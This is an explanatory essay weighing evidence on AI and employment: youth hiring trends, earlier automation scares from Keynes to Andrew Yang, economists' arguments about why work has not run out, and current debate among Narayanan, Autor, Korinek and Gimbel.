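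American Compass noted in 2025 that employment in software publishing and computer systems design was less than 2% below its 2022 peak and 15% higher than five years earlier. However, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Both findings can be right, because young developers are a small part of the industry.

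American Compass also cites the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, which found that unemployment was rising most slowly in the jobs most susceptible to AI. That seems to contradict the Stanford findings, but official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked as a programmer is not counted as an unemployed programmer, so these rates miss the people most likely to be affected.

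Evidence on AI and youth hiring differs between France and Canada. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

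The Canadian result suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline. When few people quit, employers have few jobs to fill. If a company normally hires ten graduates a year to replace ten people who leave, it will hire only seven when three of those ten stay. Its youth hiring falls by 30%, even though its headcount is unchanged and AI played no part. The American labor market has looked much like this in 2026.

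Jobs exposed to AI did worse than other jobs in France and the United States, which a general hiring slump cannot explain. AI is an obvious possible cause, but these jobs also share other traits. Most are desk jobs, and many are in technology and finance, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, the same year ChatGPT appeared. Comparing workers within the same company removes part of this problem, but it does not rule out that companies were cutting office recruits in particular for reasons unrelated to AI.

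Exposure scores are uncertain too. Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve, whom American Compass cites, compared ten-year-old predictions of which jobs machines could automate with recent ones. They found no correlation between the old and new predictions, or between the predictions and what happened. Random errors in the scores would tend to make the youth gap look smaller than it is, so such errors cannot easily explain the gap, but a score that mainly picks out office jobs could be seriously misleading.

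Judging by the American and French studies, something is probably going wrong for young people in exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. A stronger test would compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times and check whether each hired fewer juniors soon afterward. The evidence is compatible with the early stages of what Amodei predicts for entry-level office jobs, but the losses so far are much smaller than his upper estimate of half.

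If AI is the cause, the effects may eventually appear in the shortage figures as well. Junior lawyers and programmers become senior ones by doing the routine work that AI now does. Companies that stop hiring them could be short of experienced staff in ten years because of automation, so that shortage would not be evidence against job loss to AI.

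## Earlier automation scares and whether AI is different

For more than two centuries people have predicted that machines would cause lasting mass unemployment, and so far they have been wrong. The usual inference, as put in City Journal, is that if technology could make workers obsolete, the radical advances of past generations should already have done it.

Lind does not make this argument in his February 2026 essay. He came closest to it in *The Boring Age* (Lind, 2010), where he told readers of Time that they were "living in a period of stagnation" and that the gadgets of the information age had changed less than people liked to think. He was writing about computers and phones, and he no longer seems to apply that judgment to AI. Looms, tractors and factory robots replaced manual workers first, whereas Lind expects AI to start with office workers, so he thinks AI is different in this respect.

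### Keynes in 1930

John Maynard Keynes published "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" in 1930, as the Great Depression was beginning. He called technological unemployment a "temporary phase of maladjustment", though people often cite him as a prophet of joblessness. He predicted that by 2030 living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times as high, and people would need to work only about 15 hours a week.

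Keynes was right about growth, since American output per person is already well over four times its 1930 level, but he was wrong about hours. The average private-sector employee in the United States still works about 34 hours a week, because people have mostly used their higher incomes to buy more. In *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, Keynes's biographer Skidelsky (2019) adds that people dread the thought of stopping work because working for a living has been humanity's main occupation throughout history.

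US unemployment did reach about 25% in 1933, but economists generally blame bank failures and a collapse in spending, not machines.

### The alarm of the 1960s

American unemployment rose to about 7% in 1961, and many people blamed automation. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes two camps, the "expansionists," who blamed weak demand, and the "structuralists," who thought machines were the main cause. Walter Reuther, who led the auto workers' union, took a position between the two. He wanted a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace workers with machines, and he moved toward the structuralists as factory jobs kept disappearing.

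On March 22, 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent an open letter to President Lyndon Johnson. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. *A World Without Work*, a 2015 Atlantic essay, quotes the signers' warning of "a separate nation of the poor, the unskilled, the jobless". The signers set no date but wrote that the new era had already begun, and they asked for a guaranteed income for everyone.

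In February 1966, a federal commission on automation concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" and that the government had to keep demand growing as fast as the economy's capacity to produce. By then unemployment had fallen to 3.8%, after a large tax cut and a rise in military spending. Factories had kept automating, so automation cannot have been the main reason for the high unemployment of 1961. The commission still recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work.

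According to the encyclopedia article *The Triple Revolution*, the writer Martin Ford defends the letter's predictions as premature rather than wrong, because wages stagnated after about 1980 while productivity kept rising. But the signers predicted unemployment, and stagnant wages are a different problem. Calling the predictions premature is also a weak defense, because the same could be said of any forecast that hasn't come true.

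### The 47% estimate

In 2013 Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. According to Faster, Please!, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand, marking those they considered automatable as 1 and the rest as 0. A program learned from these labels which traits make a job hard to automate, then gave about 700 occupations a probability of automation. Those above 70% counted as high risk.

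Frey and Osborne called these occupations "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The New York Review of Books gave the estimate a deadline, describing the same report as predicting that nearly half of all American jobs could be lost within twenty years. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might be technically able to do, but not how many employers would find them worth buying or how many new jobs would appear. The gap between the jobs machines could do and the jobs they would actually replace is largest in poor countries. Harvard International Review's *The Captain of My Soul* (2018) cites a later report that put up to 85% of jobs in Ethiopia at risk, though wages there are so low that many machines would cost more than the workers.

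About 144 million Americans had jobs in 2013, and about 164 million do now. This refutes the headlines but not Frey and Osborne, who did not forecast total employment. Their method had a weakness, though, because it treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. In a 2016 study for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers reported and estimated that 9% of jobs were highly automatable.

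In 2013, Frey and Osborne rated paralegals among the occupations most susceptible to automation, but the number of paralegals rose over the following decade. Lind's own warning about paralegals repeats one that was premature, though he may have better grounds for it, since software then could not draft a legal brief.

### Truck drivers

Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, made truck drivers the best-known example of the next scare. "All you need is self-driving cars to destabilize society," he said in 2018, in an interview quoted in Reason's *Put 'Humanity First,' Demands 2020 Democratic Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang*. He expected that a million truckers would be out of work within a few years and that there would be riots in the streets. In November 2019 he wrote that self-driving trucks would be "terrible for millions of truck drivers". FreightWaves'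 *Yang would anoint ‘trucking czar’ if elected president* contrasts this with a study that Ike, a self-driving truck company, had released two days earlier, which found that automating long-haul routes would create more short-haul jobs.

The United States had about 2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, up from about 1.8 million in 2018. Regular freight runs with nobody in the cab began only in 2025, between Dallas and Houston. One reason for the delay is that truckers do more than drive. The Independent Institute's *Andrew Yang’s Misguided Obsession with Automation* points out that they also deal with customers, and that machines to load and unload trucks were not being widely tested. Yang was wrong about how fast automation would come, but driverless trucks may still replace many long-haul drivers.

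Mokyr (2022) observes in *Is This Time Different?* that fears of technology often appear when economic growth is weak. The scares of 1930, the early 1960s and 2013 fit this pattern, and in each case people probably blamed machines for a slump. Yang's scare and the current one do not fit, because unemployment was 3.6% when he wrote his article and is about 4% now. Today's fear may be mistaken, but it needs a different explanation.

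### Why work did not run out

Many people who predict permanent joblessness assume that the amount of work is fixed, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. Economists call this the lump of labor fallacy. *Should We Fear an AI-Induced Jobs Apocalypse?* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by the MIT labor economist David Autor to explain why two centuries of automation did not eliminate most jobs.

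Automation lowers prices, which leads people to buy more. Suppose ten people make 100 shirts a day, and a machine halves the labor that goes into each shirt. If the lower price raises sales to 250 shirts, the factory needs 12 or 13 people. If sales rise only to 120, it needs six. Farming resembles the second case, because people can eat only so much. Farms employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employ less than 2% today. But as food got cheaper, families spent more on other things, which created jobs elsewhere.

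Machines can also make the rest of a job more valuable. American banks had installed about 400,000 cash machines by 2010, yet they employed slightly more tellers than in 1980. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. But the number of tellers has fallen by more than a third since 2010, as customers have begun to bank by phone. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI, too, may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Even if so, many of those jobs may disappear later, as tellers' jobs did after 30 years.

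Finally, technology creates new occupations. Autor and several colleagues found that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles that had not existed in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have listed those jobs, so a forecaster who counts only the visible losses will be too pessimistic. For the same reason, nobody can now name the jobs that are supposed to replace those lost to AI.

### Losses behind the totals

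Total employment can recover even when many of the people who lost their jobs do not. According to the introduction to Olenick's *Automation Armageddon* (2019), the real incomes of average English workers fell for the first generation of the Industrial Revolution, and arguably for the first two. Many economic historians think wages stagnated rather than fell. In either case, a hand weaver who lost his trade in 1810 may not have lived to share in the gains.

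Modern workers suffer lasting losses too. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s for various reasons. Several years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. In Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Making Economists Rethink the Story of Automation*, Autor says older economic models assumed technology "wouldn't lower any boats", but there is now "lots of evidence people were made worse off" as digital technology spread.

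### The case that AI is different

The mechanisms that preserved employment all depend on people remaining better or cheaper than machines at something. Economists have long worried about this. In The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), the economist Alex Imas recalls that David Ricardo at first expected machinery to benefit everyone, but changed his mind during the Industrial Revolution. According to Skidelsky (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?*, people think automation is different now because machines that once replaced manual work are replacing mental work too. The blog Jabberwocking argues that if AI can do anything a human brain can do, it can also do any new jobs it creates.

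Horses are the usual example of workers who kept their jobs through earlier waves of automation but lost them to a later one. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) takes the example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, more than a century after the Industrial Revolution began. Railways had taken over long journeys, but horses still pulled carts and plows, and an optimist in 1900 could have cited a hundred years of rising horse employment. Then the internal combustion engine took over those tasks too, and by 1924 fewer than 2 million working horses were left.

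The same essay describes a hypothetical android that does everything a person can, only better, and costs $10 to buy and $1 an hour to run. No employer would then pay a person much more than $1 an hour, in an old occupation or a new one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had a similar idea in the mid-20th century, comparing automatic machines to slave labor, according to ITIF's *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* (2018).

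Economists can answer that comparative advantage would keep people in work if the androids were scarce. If every android could earn $50 an hour designing medicines, a café would have to pay $50 an hour to hire one, and a human waiter could charge almost as much. The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee a decent wage. If companies can build androids cheaply until there are enough for the cafés too, human pay falls toward $1 an hour. Clark notes that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it did not cover the cost of their feed.

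AI is still far from the perfect android, but it has become much better at office work. In programming, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did then (*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, 2026). He distinguishes this work from deciding what the council should do in future. His estimate is one manager's judgment, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. But the staff ranged from recent graduates to senior academics, and no earlier machine could have replaced them.

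The failed predictions are good evidence that forecasters exaggerate the speed of change and overlook new work, but much weaker evidence about a machine that could do most of that new work too. In Slow Boring's *Will AI take your job?*, Matthew Yglesias complains that economists rely too heavily on 250 years of industrial history. He has a point, because every machine in that period did a fairly narrow range of tasks.

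### Why replacement may be slow

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave the most developed reply in a lecture at a machine-learning conference in Seoul on July 9, 2026. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that AI may transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but argues that it will do so in stages, as electricity did. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organizations slowly adapt. A high score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI models) is evidence about the first stage, not about the organizational adaptation that employment depends on.

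Slides from another talk by Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of the gap. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If those hours became 25% more productive, overall labor productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. The figures date from 2024 and are surely too low now, but they show that many people can use AI while it affects only a small share of work.

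Narayanan concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He makes an exception to his framework for a break with the past, such as AI systems that rapidly build better versions of themselves. He also expects future jobs to be radically different.

Programming is a good test, since few regulations protect programmers. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say there is enough evidence to reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of ability. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, likewise sees no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". But looking only at layoffs leaves out the fall in employment among the youngest developers.

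Lack of trust also slows adoption. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) presents the argument that a tool must be almost flawless to work alone, while a less reliable one can still help an expert. If one mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job only about 60% of the time, but one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it about 95% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore turn an assistant into a replacement, so this obstacle could disappear faster than the others.

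Physical work is probably better protected than office work, because a company can give new software to a million office workers in a day, but somebody has to build, insure and repair every robot. People's preference for humans will permanently protect some jobs. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still pay to watch humans play. But chess supports very few professionals. Care and teaching employ far more people, and the future of those jobs depends on how much extra families or governments will pay for a human.

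### Korinek, Autor and Gimbel

In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal published a discussion among the economists Autor, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* quotes Autor as saying that technology "automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work". He did not expect a world in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value". Autor (2024) had earlier called the fear of job loss misplaced because falling birth rates would leave rich countries short of workers. This argument is less reassuring if machines can fill the vacancies.

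Korinek, an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, takes the possibility of mass job loss much more seriously. In *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do* (2026), he says that people at the AI labs do not seem to be exaggerating and are "just as terrified as I am". Their sincerity does not make them right, since the signers of the 1964 letter were presumably sincere too. But Korinek's main request, that economists plan for several scenarios, is modest. Mass job loss could lead to missed loan payments, defaults and falling demand, and the usual recovery depends on people having money to spend.

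Gimbel is more concerned with the transition. "How painful is it going to be?" she asks in the Oman Observer article *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. That depends partly on how fast it happens, and Erik Brynjolfsson says in the same article, "I don’t think it’s going to be decades this time."

In a 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil traces alarm about AI and jobs to three premises: AI will soon be able to do most white-collar tasks, employers will adopt it quickly, and too few new jobs will appear. Tawil places Korinek among the alarmed, Narayanan among "the patient", who expect AI to take over work slowly, and Autor, with a qualification, among "the excited", who expect strong job creation. Rapid adoption would therefore undermine Narayanan's case but not necessarily Autor's, which would fail only if AI also did most of the new work.
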